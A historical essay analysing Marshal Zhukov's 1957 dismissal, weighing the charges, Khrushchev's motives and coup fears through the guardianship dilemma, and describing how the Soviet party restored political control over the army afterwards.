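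Khrushchev told the October plenum that Zhukov had sent the Central Committee a memorandum recommending that the Soviet Union accept President Eisenhower's "Open Skies" plan. Under the plan, which Eisenhower had proposed at the Geneva summit of July 1955, the United States and the Soviet Union would each allow the other's reconnaissance aircraft to fly over its territory to check compliance with disarmament agreements. The Soviet leaders regarded the plan as a form of espionage. Khrushchev said that the Presidium had been astonished that the defence minister, of all people, could favour such a thing, and that Zhukov's proposal "bordered on treason".

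The leaders had a serious objection to the plan, because American pilots would have learned far more from the flights than Soviet pilots would, including where to aim in a war. The Soviet Union was much more secretive than the United States, and its secrecy helped conceal how few long-range weapons it had.

The CIA had independent evidence that Zhukov's views on inspection differed from his colleagues'. At an embassy reception in Moscow in July 1957, he said he was willing to open the whole Soviet Union to international inspection if it would contribute to a genuine disarmament agreement. One observer understood him to mean that the rest of the world would have to open up as well. In the same conversation, Zhukov said the Soviet forces numbered far fewer than the four million men usually attributed to them. He said that he would have liked to publish the figure but that Khrushchev and Bulganin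 would not agree.

This embarrassed Khrushchev, who had given the opposite impression in a CBS interview broadcast at the end of May. When asked the size of the Soviet forces, he had said that he had not expected the question and had not asked his defence minister for the number, but that his government was always ready to answer. Six weeks after Zhukov's dismissal, the same observer asked Bulganin what "adventurism" meant in the resolution. Bulganin talked at length about disarmament, and ended by saying that some people in the Soviet Union favoured inspection and control and were guilty of adventurism. The analysts reasonably took him to mean Zhukov.

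The charge of treason had a basis in fact but was wildly exaggerated. In November 1956 the Soviet government had offered to consider aerial photography over a broad belt of Europe on either side of the line between the two alliances. Zhukov was willing to go much further, but the principle of aerial inspection was already part of Soviet diplomacy. By Khrushchev's own account, Zhukov put his view in a memorandum to the Central Committee, and his colleagues argued with him and turned it down. A minister who wanted to make policy behind the party's back would not have submitted his view to the Central Committee. Kramer compares the accusation with the one against Beria in July 1953, when the leaders presented his views on Germany as unfavourably as they could.

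The CIA's analysts considered a second meaning of "adventurism", connected with the crisis between Turkey and Syria in October 1957. Zhukov may have wanted to restrain Khrushchev from risking war with the United States. He had once complained that an article of his was censored because its description of atomic weapons might frighten people. If he did oppose Khrushchev over Syria, Khrushchev could have argued that the minister was failing to support Soviet diplomacy with a credible threat. But this is little more than a guess, since Zhukov made a hard-line speech on the crisis while in Albania and had acted quickly in Hungary the year before. The analysts thought that adventurism had contributed much less to his fall than the other two published charges, because he could do nothing about foreign policy without openly defying the Presidium, and nobody accused him of that.

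### The case for collective rule

The most general accusation was that Zhukov had tried to remove the army from party control and establish a one-man dictatorship over it. Khrushchev supported this charge by arguing, independently of the film and the memorandum, that senior party members were supposed to divide responsibility among themselves and that no single official could "take on all the functions of the Central Committee". He applied this to the First Secretary as well as to the defence minister.

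The argument is a serious one, because a group of leaders can govern jointly only if each can find out what the others are doing and the group can overrule any member. The defence minister already commanded more force than all the rest. If he also controlled the political officers who reported on his commanders, chose the heads of the security service and decided what intelligence his colleagues saw, they would have to take his word for the state of the army. They would still have the legal right to dismiss him, but they might not know they needed to until he openly disobeyed them, when it could be too late to act.

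On this view, the party did not need to prove that Zhukov was disloyal. An honest minister would have posed the same danger to the other leaders, because they could not have told him apart from a dishonest one. His successor would also have inherited the same powers. Party doctrine supported this view. Kletskov's 1962 thesis opens by stating that the Communist Party's leadership of the armed forces is the foundation of everything military.

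The principle of collective leadership sets no clear limit on a minister's authority. Any energetic minister gathers information and promotes people he trusts, and his rivals can always describe this as usurping the functions of the collective. Khrushchev also applied the principle selectively, since he was accumulating high offices himself.

Khrushchev's own weak record does not refute the principle, which would have counted against him too, but it means the principle alone cannot show what Zhukov had done. To show that, Zhukov's accusers needed evidence about how he ran his ministry.

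### When did "Bonapartism" enter the case?

None of the three offences listed in the CIA's summary of the published resolution mentions Bonapartism, although histories of the affair often say that the party dismissed Zhukov for it. Kramer does not report the word in his account of the plenum either, but Khrushchev's talk of a one-man dictatorship in the armed forces came close to the same idea. It remains uncertain whether any speaker at the plenum used the word.

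In a June 1959 study, CIA analysts mentioned a "Bonapartist coup" only as a theory that outsiders had proposed to explain Khrushchev's action. They noted that neither the Central Committee nor the senior party men and officers who attacked Zhukov afterwards had accused him of "antiparty" motives, the charge made against Molotov and Malenkov. The one partial exception they knew of was Marshal Chuikov, who accused Zhukov of "revisionism" at a Ukrainian party congress in January 1959, but nobody had repeated the accusation by the time of the study.

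Malinovsky's phrase "fresh-baked Bonaparte" is known from Time's 1960 article, which gives no date or occasion for it. By 1963, *The Purge of Marshal Zhukov* listed both "adventurism and Bonapartism" among the official charges, drawing on the resolution, a speech by Konev and "subsequent statements". The summary of the resolution includes only "adventurism", so "Bonapartism" probably came from Konev or the later statements.

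Most likely, the leaders dismissed Zhukov in 1957 for escaping party control, and party spokesmen only later called this offence Bonapartism. The leaders had reasons to avoid the word at first. It would have accused a minister of intending to seize power, and people would have asked why he was free and waiting for a new job. The country was also about to celebrate the fortieth anniversary of the revolution, with communist leaders from around the world as guests. And the Supreme Court had only recently cleared Tukhachevsky of a similar suspicion. These motives are guesses, but they fit the caution of the published text.

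In the memoirs he dictated after his own fall in 1964, Khrushchev presented the dismissal as a way of preventing a South American-style military takeover. The Central Committee's published resolution on the October 1957 dismissal had not made that accusation.

### Was there a plot?

Nobody has produced evidence that Zhukov planned a coup. From 26 October his accusers controlled the ministry, the security service and his papers, and they had every reason to publish anything incriminating. They named no fellow conspirators, no date and no units that were to move, and they did not put him on trial. After reading the plenum files, Kramer thought it clear that fear of a coup was not the motive for the dismissal.

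Zhukov's behaviour that month is also hard to reconcile with a plot to seize power, since he spent three weeks abroad and flew home as soon as the Presidium summoned him.

Some evidence points the other way, though none of it is strong. Khrushchev recalled in his memoirs that when Moskalenko accused Zhukov of wanting power, Zhukov retorted that Moskalenko himself had urged him to take it. If the exchange took place, at least one senior officer had talked or joked about a coup, and Zhukov had not reported him. But the story comes from the man who gained most from Zhukov's removal, and even in his account the urging came from Moskalenko. In his remark about the tanks in June, Zhukov was denying that he had ordered any troops to move. The sabotage school could have served a plot, but it could also have served the purpose Zhukov gave for it, and it would have taken time to produce trained men.

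### Could he have seized power?

It is harder to tell whether Zhukov could have carried out a coup. The CIA's analysts doubted it. They thought observers had exaggerated his personal support in the armed forces, and they pointed to the party and security agents at every level of the army.

The commanders' behaviour in October partly supports this view, since they abandoned Zhukov within days. But by then Khrushchev had spoken to them first and Zhukov could not give orders. Their votes do not show what they would have done in August if Zhukov, still minister, had telephoned to say that the Presidium was in danger. A coup in Moscow would have required only a few reliable units near the Kremlin and enough confusion to keep the rest of the army in barracks.

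June 1957 is the best test available, and it supports a narrower claim, that Zhukov could stop other people from using the army and could block a change of leader. Whether he could make himself the leader was never tested. In June he was defending the party's First Secretary and asking for a plenum, as the party rules allowed. Officers who would obey him in that cause might have refused to help him arrest the entire leadership.

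Zhukov's colleagues cared less about this difference than historians do. A defence minister who can decide which side wins a quarrel in the Presidium has great influence over it, even if he could never rule alone. After June, every member knew that the next quarrel might also depend on Zhukov.

### Was the ministry escaping supervision?

The claim that the Ministry of Defence was becoming harder for the party to supervise has the strongest evidence, and that evidence depends least on the October speeches. Zhukov's ban on criticism of commanders and his attacks on the Main Political Directorate were on record long before anyone wanted to dismiss him. The CIA's analysts, who were sceptical about a coup, thought he had reached for more political power than the party would allow any leader who also controlled the army, but did not think he had consciously set out to gain power over his colleagues.

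According to the plenum records, Suslov said that only a "petty tyrant" would have tried to weaken the military councils in the districts. He also said that Zhukov had stopped convening the Higher Military Council and then proposed abolishing it. That council let party leaders hear directly from every district and fleet commander, with the minister present but unable to speak for them.

Suslov had an interest in making these proposals sound sinister, but his audience could check at least part of the story. The Presidium members in the hall and the district commanders knew whether the Higher Military Council had met.

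Zhukov had weakened several of the means by which the party leaders watched the army, and had probably concealed at least one important project from them, but the party had not lost control of the ministry. Suslov told the plenum that the Presidium had rejected the "unwise proposal" to abolish the council, which means that Zhukov had asked for its consent and accepted its refusal. The leaders had also turned down his memorandum on Open Skies. Zheltov could still complain to them, Mamsurov had told them about the school, and they replaced Zhukov in an afternoon.

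Kramer goes further in Zhukov's defence. He calls the affair little more than a personal clash between the two men, and argues that most of the problems raised at the plenum had existed for years before Zhukov became minister. He accepts that Zhukov wanted a more orderly chain of command and fewer opportunities for insubordination, but treats this as a matter of discipline. Yet even if Zhukov's reasons were purely military, the change could also weaken party supervision by leaving the party with less knowledge of its own army.

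## Why Khrushchev removed an ally and why no officer defended him

Khrushchev could have had another reason for dismissing Zhukov even if he believed every charge against him. Writers have proposed four main reasons: that Khrushchev feared a coup, that he was gathering power for himself, that Zhukov would not share command of the army with the party apparatus, and that the army and the party had fallen out over policy. Each implies different conduct by the leaders in October 1957 and afterwards, but the evidence about motives is thin. When Mark Kramer wrote his study for the bulletin of the Cold War International History Project, the archives had not released the notes of the Presidium meetings of 19 and 26 October, so he had to infer Khrushchev's reasons largely from a plenum that Khrushchev had staged.

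### Fear of a coup

Khrushchev himself gave this explanation in his memoirs, and some outsiders had guessed it in 1957. *The Fall of Zhukov* suggested that Zhukov's support in June might have frightened Khrushchev more than his enemies' speeches did. That is plausible, since a politician who owes his survival to the defence minister knows that the minister could have decided otherwise.

If Khrushchev had expected a coup, he would probably have moved against Zhukov's friends as well. He did relieve General Shtemenko as head of military intelligence, but CIA analysts observed in 1959 that the high command otherwise stayed remarkably stable during and after the dismissal. Khrushchev gave the ministry to another marshal with a strong war record and let Zhukov go home.

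Khrushchev prepared the dismissal carefully, speaking to the commanders while Zhukov was abroad. This is the best evidence of fear, but it does not show that he thought Zhukov was planning anything. Dismissing even a loyal defence minister is dangerous because it may provoke him, and Khrushchev's caution shows that he took this danger seriously.

The CIA's analysts also saw signs that Khrushchev enjoyed having an internationally famous hero at his side. A Western diplomat noticed that Zhukov had a "look of pride and almost adoration" when the two appeared together, and deferred to Khrushchev as his senior. The analysts put little weight on such impressions, because Zhukov had also seemed friendly with Stalin less than a year before Stalin sent him to Odessa.

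### A rival out of the way

Kramer sees the dismissal as the latest stage in Khrushchev's consolidation of power, after the defeats of Beria, Malenkov and Molotov. On this view, Khrushchev would have wanted to remove anyone still strong enough to stand up to him, and the charges were only a means of doing so. Zhukov fits this description because his reputation came from the war, whereas most of the other Presidium members owed their seats to Khrushchev.

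The aftermath counts against a rival theory, considered by the CIA's analysts, that Khrushchev's opponents forced Zhukov's dismissal on him to deprive him of the army's support. Time's *The Lonely Summit*, written as the affair was dying down, described Khrushchev as alone and unchallenged, though with new enemies in the middle ranks of officialdom. Opponents strong enough to force the dismissal would hardly have let one of his supporters, Malinovsky, take over the ministry.

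The historian Joseph Torigian argues in *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (2022) that personal prestige, old antagonisms, manoeuvre and control of force shaped the power struggles after Stalin and after Mao more than policy debates or party rules did. The importance of prestige would help to explain why Khrushchev spent so much of his plenum speech on Zhukov's war record. He could remove Zhukov from his offices by a vote, but the marshal would keep his reputation unless somebody damaged it.

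Khrushchev's consolidation of power does not explain why the crisis came in October or why it began with a quarrel about political officers. It would account equally well for the removal of any strong colleague at any time.

### A minister who would not share command

The CIA's analysts concluded that Zhukov had made his dismissal necessary by his arrogance and his refusal to share command of the armed forces with the party apparatus. In their view, he was devoted to his duty as he understood it, lacked political tact, and insisted on using powers that a minister and Presidium member had only in theory. He also threatened to dismiss Zheltov, the party's chief representative in the army, on his own authority. This made the matter urgent, because no minister could be free to do that.

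If this is right, the trouble should have started in the Main Political Directorate, and a more accommodating minister could have kept his job. The first part is well supported. Zheltov's report to the Presidium set off the final moves, and the letter that followed dealt with political training. While Zhukov was abroad, the Directorate's official title also changed from "of the Ministry of Defence" to "of the Soviet Army and Navy". Some observers inferred that the party had taken the Directorate away from the ministry and dismissed Zhukov for refusing to accept the loss. The CIA's analysts doubted this because the order of names in later official lists suggested that the Directorate had kept its double status.

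The second part is harder to accept, because the Presidium had already overruled Zhukov on the Higher Military Council and on aerial inspection, and he had stayed in office and obeyed. It could also have ruled in Zheltov's favor and told Zhukov to keep working with him. The leaders do not seem to have tried this, which suggests that at least some of them wanted more than a settlement.

Paul Cocks's *The Purge of Marshal Zhukov* attributed the removal to the dynamics of what he called the totalitarian system rather than to the two men. If the system was responsible, any minister who cut back party control would also have been removed. In "The Zhukov Affair Reconsidered" (1977) and a later book on the political officers, the political scientist Timothy Colton argued that commanders and political officers usually worked together and shared many interests, and he rejected the view of the affair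 as a conflict between the army and the party. His argument weakens the CIA's explanation, because political officers who sided with their commanders were poor monitors, and the party had less to lose when Zhukov restricted them. It does not resolve the difficulty over Zheltov, who plainly had not sided with Zhukov.

### Stalin's record and a divided officer corps

Deutscher, writing in November 1957, described tension between the party and an important section of the officers, but he thought the main issue was how far to go in undoing Stalin's rule. He had heard that at the June plenum Zhukov read out letters that Zinoviev, Kamenev and Bukharin, leaders of the defeated oppositions, had sent to the Politburo. This reopened the question of clearing their names. By Deutscher's account, Zhukov then demanded in Leningrad that those who had conducted the purges stand trial. Khrushchev had run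 the party in Moscow and Ukraine during the purges and could not have felt safe. After beating Molotov, Khrushchev adopted much of his tone, taking a harder line abroad and tightening control over writers and historians. Zhukov would not follow him.

The plenum record supports part of this, since Zhukov had spoken there of guilt beyond the ringleaders and of criminal penalties. With those views and access to the archives, he was a threat to Khrushchev even if he never used the army against him. Nobody mentioned this in October, but Khrushchev was unlikely to raise it himself.

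Deutscher's account of the army is less convincing. He divided the senior officers into two camps, one around Zhukov that wanted more reform and another around Marshal Vasilevsky that was nationalist and wary of liberalisation. Deutscher thought Khrushchev had appealed to the second camp but could not make Vasilevsky minister, because Vasilevsky was too closely associated with Stalin's last years. Khrushchev instead chose Malinovsky, whom Deutscher called politically colourless. If the army had been divided this way, Zhukov's camp should have protested and Vasilevsky's should have benefited. But no major commander protested, and Vasilevsky left the ministry in December 1957.

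The explanations are more compatible than their proponents allowed. Khrushchev had good reason to want a defence minister who depended on him, and Zhukov's readiness to reopen the question of Stalin's purges probably strengthened that reason. The quarrel with Zheltov then gave Khrushchev an occasion to remove Zhukov and a respectable party principle to justify it. The evidence that a coup was expected is weaker, and a conflict between the army as a whole and the party is the explanation hardest to reconcile with what the officers did.

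### The officers' silence

The CIA had evidence that those who served under Zhukov considered him ruthless and too strict, although he had protected commanders from criticism by their subordinates. After he fell, the authorities repealed his disciplinary decree, Order No. 060, and relaxed discipline generally. Marshal Biryuzov told the Moscow communists that Zhukov ignored other people's opinions, seldom met military personnel and tried to impress on everyone that he was outstanding. Jorden of *The New York Times* heard that Zhukov had become unapproachable, and even insulting, to old comrades. Some of Jorden's informants thought that pressure from within the army had brought Zhukov down.

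Biryuzov was speaking at a meeting called to condemn Zhukov, and Jorden's informants were anonymous. The repeal of the decree is better evidence that Zhukov's political enemies were not the only people who complained about discipline, because the new leadership would not otherwise have needed to soften it.

Some of the marshals also had something to gain. The CIA's analysts described Malinovsky, Konev, Moskalenko and Biryuzov as careerists who may have taken some pleasure in attacking Zhukov. The leaders had encouraged such rivalry for years. The CIA's study of September 1955 discussed the build-up of Konev as a counterweight to Zhukov. Deutscher thought Khrushchev had relied on these rivals more than on the political police, which he had been trying to strengthen without much success.

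An officer who liked Zhukov could achieve little by defending him. Malinovsky had already been running the ministry for two days when the plenum met. Several officers speaking together might have embarrassed Khrushchev, but one officer alone would have ended his career without helping Zhukov. To act together, they would first have had to sound one another out, and anyone they approached might have reported the conversation. The CIA heard that the leaders polled the officers separately on the dismissal, which would have made dissenters even easier to identify.

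The police and party networks inside the army had the same effect in ordinary times, and in 1955 the CIA's analysts also noted a general tendency to conform among officers and men. After Stalin's death the army became more active in politics, and the CIA believed that by the end of 1953 the top professional officers had an uneasy alliance with the party leaders. The officers had won this position by helping the leaders against Beria. Konev's career shows how the alliance worked. He took Khrushchev's side when he presided at Beria's trial, when he led the delegation to the Presidium with Ignatov in June 1957, and when he denounced Zhukov in October.

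Kramer argues that senior commanders stayed silent mainly because the norm of obedience to the party outweighed any wish they may have had to defend Zhukov, even mildly. He adds that a substantial number of career officers had backed the removal, so the leaders did not have to impose it on a united army. Zhukov's own submission then reinforced the norm, because no lesser officer could claim a right that the country's most famous soldier had given up.

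Kramer may be right that officers accepted a norm of civilian supremacy, but their silence alone cannot establish it. Officers who resented Zhukov, wanted promotion or feared informers would have stayed silent too, just like those who believed in civilian supremacy. Most officers probably had more than one of these motives.

What people said outside the meetings is more revealing. The CIA received many reports of such talk after the dismissal and found surprisingly little personal support for Zhukov in the armed forces. One source said that ordinary soldiers had regarded him as a "father figure" and that concern for their welfare declined after he left. More often, people complained about Khrushchev's methods, above all that he had overthrown Zhukov while the marshal was abroad. At the reception for the fortieth anniversary of the revolution, other military leaders snubbed Konev. The analysts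 took this as distaste for how fiercely he had attacked Zhukov, since they saw few signs of sympathy for Zhukov himself.

At least one commander may have gone further. Khrushchev told party members of the Moscow Military District that the head of a Central Asian district had refused to return from holiday to pass on the letter of 19 October, and had ordered his chief political officer to do nothing about it. CIA analysts thought Khrushchev meant General Aleksandr Luchinsky, who lost command of the Turkestan Military District after Zhukov's fall. The accusation comes from Khrushchev, and Luchinsky may just have wanted to finish his holiday. If it is true, this is the only known act of resistance by a senior officer.

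### The guardianship dilemma

Khrushchev faced what political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. A ruler needs armed forces strong enough to defeat his enemies, but forces that strong can also overthrow him. *The Guardianship Dilemma*, by McMahon and Slantchev (2015), calls this one of the oldest problems of government and cites a count attributing more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002 to coups.

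McMahon and Slantchev dispute the usual conclusion that a serious foreign threat makes a coup more likely because the ruler has to build up the army. A general who seizes power must face the foreign enemy himself, and power is worth less to him if he expects to lose.

In their model a ruler chooses a general and gives him resources. Let s be the probability that a coup succeeds, q the probability that the general's forces then defeat the outside threat, b the benefit he enjoys as a loyal servant, and c the cost of attempting a coup. Ruling in his own right is worth 1, and defeat is worth 0. If he stays loyal he can expect q × b. If he attempts a coup he can expect s × q − c, because he has to win twice. He therefore stays loyal when

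q × (s − b) ≤ c.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that s is 0.75, b is 0.4 and c is 0.1. The left side is about 0.26 when the enemy is weak (q = 0.75), so the general rebels. It falls to about 0.09 when the enemy is strong (q = 0.25), so he stays loyal.

A ruler who knows how serious the threat is can choose rewards and resources that keep the general loyal, though this sometimes makes the army less effective. According to McMahon and Slantchev, balancing loyalty and effectiveness becomes much harder when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. The ruler may then prepare for a large threat when the real one is small, and give the general enough strength to make a coup worthwhile.

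If Zhukov did keep military intelligence to himself, as his accusers said, the Presidium was in the position the model describes and could not have judged how tempted he might be to rebel. But the model fits only loosely, because its general either obeys or attempts a coup, whereas Zhukov's influence in June came from choosing a side in a quarrel among politicians.

McMahon and Slantchev also question the common view that dictators prefer loyal mediocrities to able generals. They argue that a ruler does better to appoint a capable officer and give him fewer resources, because resources are expensive and competence adds no expense. They cite the fate of Saddam Hussein's senior officers after the Iran–Iraq war as evidence. Khrushchev's choice of Malinovsky fits their argument, because Malinovsky had commanded large armies successfully.

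### When rulers purge

A powerful general is best able to resist dismissal when a ruler has most reason to fear him. Koga, in *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, argued that dictators therefore wait to purge until the people who could remove them are weak. A coup, whether it succeeds or fails, leaves this elite less able to coordinate for a time, which gives the dictator an opportunity. Koga found strong support for this in data on military purges under 438 dictators in 110 countries between 1969 and 2003. Under the name Jun Sudduth, the same scholar returned to the subject in an article, *Strategic logic of elite purges in dictatorships* (2016).

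The Zhukov case falls outside those years, and the attempt to depose Khrushchev in June 1957 was a committee vote without troops, but the resemblance is still close. After the attempt failed, the plenum expelled its leaders, who would have been the most likely allies for anyone who wanted to oppose Khrushchev in October. Zhukov had helped to defeat them, although they were the only group in the Presidium that might have found him useful.

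A simple rule makes the reasoning explicit. A ruler should remove a commander if

L × (p_keep − p_remove) > C.

L is what the ruler would lose in a coup, p_keep is the probability of a coup if he keeps the commander, and p_remove is the probability of one if he tries to remove him. C is the military competence lost by replacing the commander. The left side is the expected loss that the ruler avoids by trying to remove him.

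Suppose, using invented numbers, that L is 100, C is 2 and p_keep is 5 per cent throughout 1957. In June, when Zhukov was in Moscow and the opposition was seeking his support, an attempt to dismiss him might have carried a 10 per cent risk of a coup. The left side is then 100 × (0.05 − 0.10), or −5, which is less than C, so Khrushchev keeps him. By late October the opposition was gone, Zhukov was in Albania, the senior commanders had agreed to the dismissal and Malinovsky was ready to take over. If these changes cut the risk to 1 per cent, the left side becomes 100 × (0.05 − 0.01), or 4, which is more than C, so Khrushchev removes him.

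Zhukov's conduct does not cause this change. The risk of keeping him is 5 per cent in both months, and the decision reverses as soon as the risk of removing him falls below 3 per cent. A commander who judges his safety by his own behaviour can therefore miss the danger, as Zhukov apparently did when he took leave of his colleagues on good terms. The example also brings Kramer's explanation closer to Khrushchev's own. Khrushchev need not have expected a coup, because even a small chance of losing everything was reason enough to remove Zhukov once doing so carried little risk.

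Nobody can measure these quantities, however, and the result is sensitive to them. If C were 5 instead of 2, Khrushchev would have kept Zhukov in October as well. Losing a commander can also do more harm than it appears to. In *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, Goldring and Matthews (2023) studied dictators who had come to power through regime-changing coups. They argued that purging men who control armed force is especially harmful to the ruler because these men help him against outside threats. Sudduth (2026) raised the same problem in *Double-Edged Swords* after China placed its highest-ranking general, Zhang Youxia, under investigation in January 2026. A purge may damage the army, or it may remove an obstacle to war.

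The rule also treats p_keep as fixed, although it depends on what the commander expects. If Zhukov had learned in Albania that his colleagues meant to dismiss him, he would have had more reason to act first, so secrecy mattered. Purging one general also gives the next one grounds for suspicion. Khrushchev needed the Presidium's consent as well, and its members could have had their own estimates of what they would lose in a coup.

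Finally, a general can destroy a ruler without a coup. Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that soldiers can also decline to defend a ruler against an uprising or a rebellion. Something similar can happen in a quarrel among politicians, and Zhukov could have ruined Khrushchev in June by remaining on exercises. The rule leaves that risk out. Removing Zhukov did not end the risk. Malinovsky was still minister of defence when the Presidium deposed Khrushchev in October 1964, and the army did nothing to save Khrushchev.

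## How the party rebuilt its control of the army after 1957

Zhukov's dismissal did not by itself undo his changes. Officers still spent little time in political classes, many commanders had grown used to silence at party meetings, and nobody had settled whether the Main Political Directorate answered first to the minister or to the party. The leaders had begun restoring party control while Zhukov was still abroad. Most of what is known about their measures comes from the CIA's 1959 study, whose analysts read extracts from the new rules in the Soviet press but never saw the full texts.

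### A new title, a council seat and more classes

Sometime between 4 and 24 October 1957, the Main Political Directorate dropped "of the Ministry of Defence" from its title. It still answered to both the ministry and the party's Central Committee, and nobody's duties are known to have changed. But the old title had supported Zhukov's view that the Directorate was his to run, and without it a later minister would find it harder to make the same claim.

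In their letter of 19 October, the party leaders reportedly also ordered that the Directorate's head join the ministry's top military council. The CIA called it the Supreme Military Council, and it was probably the Higher Military Council that Zhukov had wanted to abolish. The Directorate's head could already complain to the party leaders about a minister's decision. On the council, he could also object to plans while the minister and the commanders were still discussing them. The analysts had no direct confirmation that he joined, but thought it likely because the party was making a similar change in the military districts.

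Until then, each military district had two senior political posts, a political member of the Military Council and a chief of the political directorate. The party now gave both posts in each district to one general. The first known to hold both was Lieutenant General N. M. Aleksandrov in the Kiev Military District, to whom the Soviet press gave both titles on 30 October 1957. The general who received reports from the district's political officers now also sat, as its political member, on the council that could act on them.

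Because one post replaced two, at least half of the top political officers in the districts and groups of forces had to leave their jobs. Over the next year, an unusually large number left and received no new appointment. Some may have been Zhukov's supporters, but the analysts saw a reorganisation rather than a purge. The party thus began restoring political control by cutting senior political posts, even though Zhukov had made enemies partly by complaining that the political departments were overstaffed. Many district commanders changed as well, mostly for ordinary reasons. One had died, and Marshal Grechko's return from Germany to head the ground forces set off a chain of transfers.

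The last of these early measures was more political instruction for every officer. In mid-November 1957 the Directorate announced that officers would spend more than twice as many hours in political theory classes in 1958, and attributed the idea to the officers. On 10 January 1958 Major General N. M. Mironov, the head of the Directorate's propaganda department, wrote in *Red Star* that political instruction would again concentrate on political themes and that attendance at lectures was compulsory. By 1959 every officer had to attend at least 50 hours of political lectures a year.

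Fifty hours is slightly less than an hour a week. If the doubling produced this minimum, each officer lost a little over 25 more hours a year, or three to four working days.

### Why a soldier replaced Zheltov

Zheltov won his quarrel with Zhukov but kept his post for only about two months afterwards. Sometime between 27 December 1957 and 10 January 1958, the leaders made him head of the Central Committee's administrative department, which approved appointments and checked the work of the security service, the border guards and the public prosecutors. Colonel General Filipp Golikov, then head of the armoured forces' academy, took over the Directorate. He had commanded troops at the front in the war with Germany and held staff and diplomatic posts, but had never held a senior position in the political apparatus.

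The CIA's analysts considered several reasons why the leaders replaced Zheltov. He may have been unpopular with lower-level commanders. The leaders may also have wanted to show that the political apparatus shared the blame for the affair and that no general purge of officers would follow. Or they may have replaced him because they could not agree on how to change the political apparatus, as they had done before with difficult policy questions.

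The last explanation fits best with what happened afterwards, because the Directorate continued to answer to both the ministry and the party. Golikov's appointment at first suggested that the leaders had left it to the ministry alone, in which case Zheltov might have taken the party's supervision of political work to his new department. But the leaders evidently preferred to keep the ambiguity and appoint somebody whom commanders would respect. Golikov had led troops in the field, so commanders could not dismiss him as a commissar, as they could Zheltov.

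Golikov, a soldier, became a full member of the Central Committee and a marshal, but in 1962 Aleksei Yepishev replaced him as head of the Directorate and held the post until 1985. The CIA's *The Soviet Political Scene* (1964), a memorandum on the first weeks after Khrushchev's fall, called Yepishev a party careerist and a purely political general, whereas Golikov had presumably had the army's interests at heart.

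### Reprimands for gunnery

In January and February 1958 the party held conferences in every military district and fleet to explain how officers were to carry out the October resolution. Political officers were to tell their commanders about failings in training, morale and discipline and recommend remedies, and the two were then to act together. Political officers were also to call meetings at which party members could suggest improvements. Commanders were to attend and accept justified criticism, and the leaders insisted that this did not weaken one-man command.

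The press criticised both political officers and commanders. At first it was harsher on the political officers, perhaps because the leaders did not want them to take Zhukov's fall as permission to do as they liked. On 18 February the navy's newspaper mocked "dry-land" political workers who had never been up a gangplank, but it also scolded captains who neglected their sailors' political education.

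In companies and battalions, party members went much further than the conferences had recommended. Party bureaus summoned commanders to report on their units and criticised them, arguing that all communists were equal. On 24 May *Red Star* described a bureau that had heard a company commander report on his unit's gunnery practice, then reprimanded him and entered the reprimand on his record.

A company commander was a junior officer, and the bureau could include men he commanded. A reprimand on his party record might count against him when he came up for promotion. Yet the bureau could claim to be following the April 1957 Instructions, which protected a commander's orders, because it had criticised his company's shooting and not his orders. This distinction gave him little protection in practice, since an officer who expects his subordinates to punish him for poor results has good reason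 to ask them how to train his company, or to set easier exercises.

Some party officials saw the danger. On 7 March a major who was party secretary of a regiment had objected to making commanders submit general reports, because this interfered with the orders that the Instructions protected. His reading of the Instructions was close to Zhukov's, though the party had condemned Zhukov four months earlier for weakening its organisations.

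The CIA's analysts suggested two causes for the excessive criticism of commanders. Soldiers resented the commanders who had enforced Zhukov's severe discipline and enjoyed the chance to answer back. Some political officers were also still using party meetings to attack commanders. Newspaper reports of individual cases cannot show how common either was, but the leadership took the problem seriously enough to intervene.

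The correction began in May 1958, when *Red Star* attacked the conduct of party organisations, and it led to a revision of the Instructions. The revised Instructions allowed a unit's party organisation to discipline any of its members for party offences except the commander and the political officer. It is unclear from the published extracts whether this exempted only the head of the unit, in which case a battalion's party organisation could still reprimand its company commanders.

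That summer the heads of the districts' political directorates wrote articles arbitrating between commanders and party organisations. They told party organisations, and by implication the political officers who guided them, not to take over a commander's work. They also criticised commanders who rejected justified criticism or used their military rank against a party secretary.

### The rules of 1958 and an officer for both jobs

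In the second half of 1958 the leadership issued the revised Instructions, new Instructions for the Komsomol, and regulations for the Military Councils, the political departments and the schools where officers, including generals and admirals, studied Marxism-Leninism. The CIA lacked the full texts and considered this a significant gap in its knowledge. From extracts, its analysts judged that the party had worked hard to define everyone's role but that much still depended on how well a commander and his political officer got along.

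By the end of 1958, the imaginary tank regiment of 1954 and early 1957 would have worked differently again. The colonel can no longer easily hold night exercises during political classes, because attendance is compulsory. His political officer, a major, is expected to warn him that the crews are exhausted. The colonel can no longer stop the party meeting from discussing the accidents, but the meeting may not reprimand him or countermand his order. If he ignores the warnings, the major's complaint can reach a general who runs the district's political directorate and sits on its Military Council.

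In *Pravda* on 29 August 1958, Golikov called for the army to move commanders into political work and political officers into command, as a way to reduce the friction between them. Malinovsky supported him in *Red Star* on 1 November. Zhukov had wanted political officers to learn enough soldiering to understand their commanders, whereas Golikov and Malinovsky wanted officers who could do either job.

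Moving officers between command and political posts would have removed many quarrels, but it could also have weakened the system it was meant to repair. The party benefited from political officers partly because they saw a regiment differently from the men who commanded it. Commanders greatly outnumbered them, so if officers moved freely between the two careers, former commanders would soon fill most of the political posts and would probably sympathise with the colonels they were supposed to watch. The CIA's analysts foresaw that the leaders might stop the exchange for this reason. If it succeeded completely, the party could instead abolish political officers and leave political work to each unit's party organisation.

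By June 1959, Golikov himself was the only senior commander who had moved into political work, and no political officer at district level had received a command. The analysts expected any real exchange to start at lower levels, and thought political officers would find the move harder than commanders would. The CIA was still examining the "interchangeability" of the two kinds of officer in 1980, so they were still separate professions after more than twenty years of encouragement to move between them.

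### What the restored control cost

Nobody is known to have measured how the changes affected the army's readiness for war. The extra classes took a few days a year from each officer, a small loss unless units were already short of training time, as Zhukov believed they were. The reprimands of 1958 could have done more damage by making commanders cautious. The leadership evidently thought so, since it restrained the party organisations within months. But party members could again raise problems that a commander might have preferred to hide, such as dangerous exercises or unlit barracks, and some of those problems also made units less effective.

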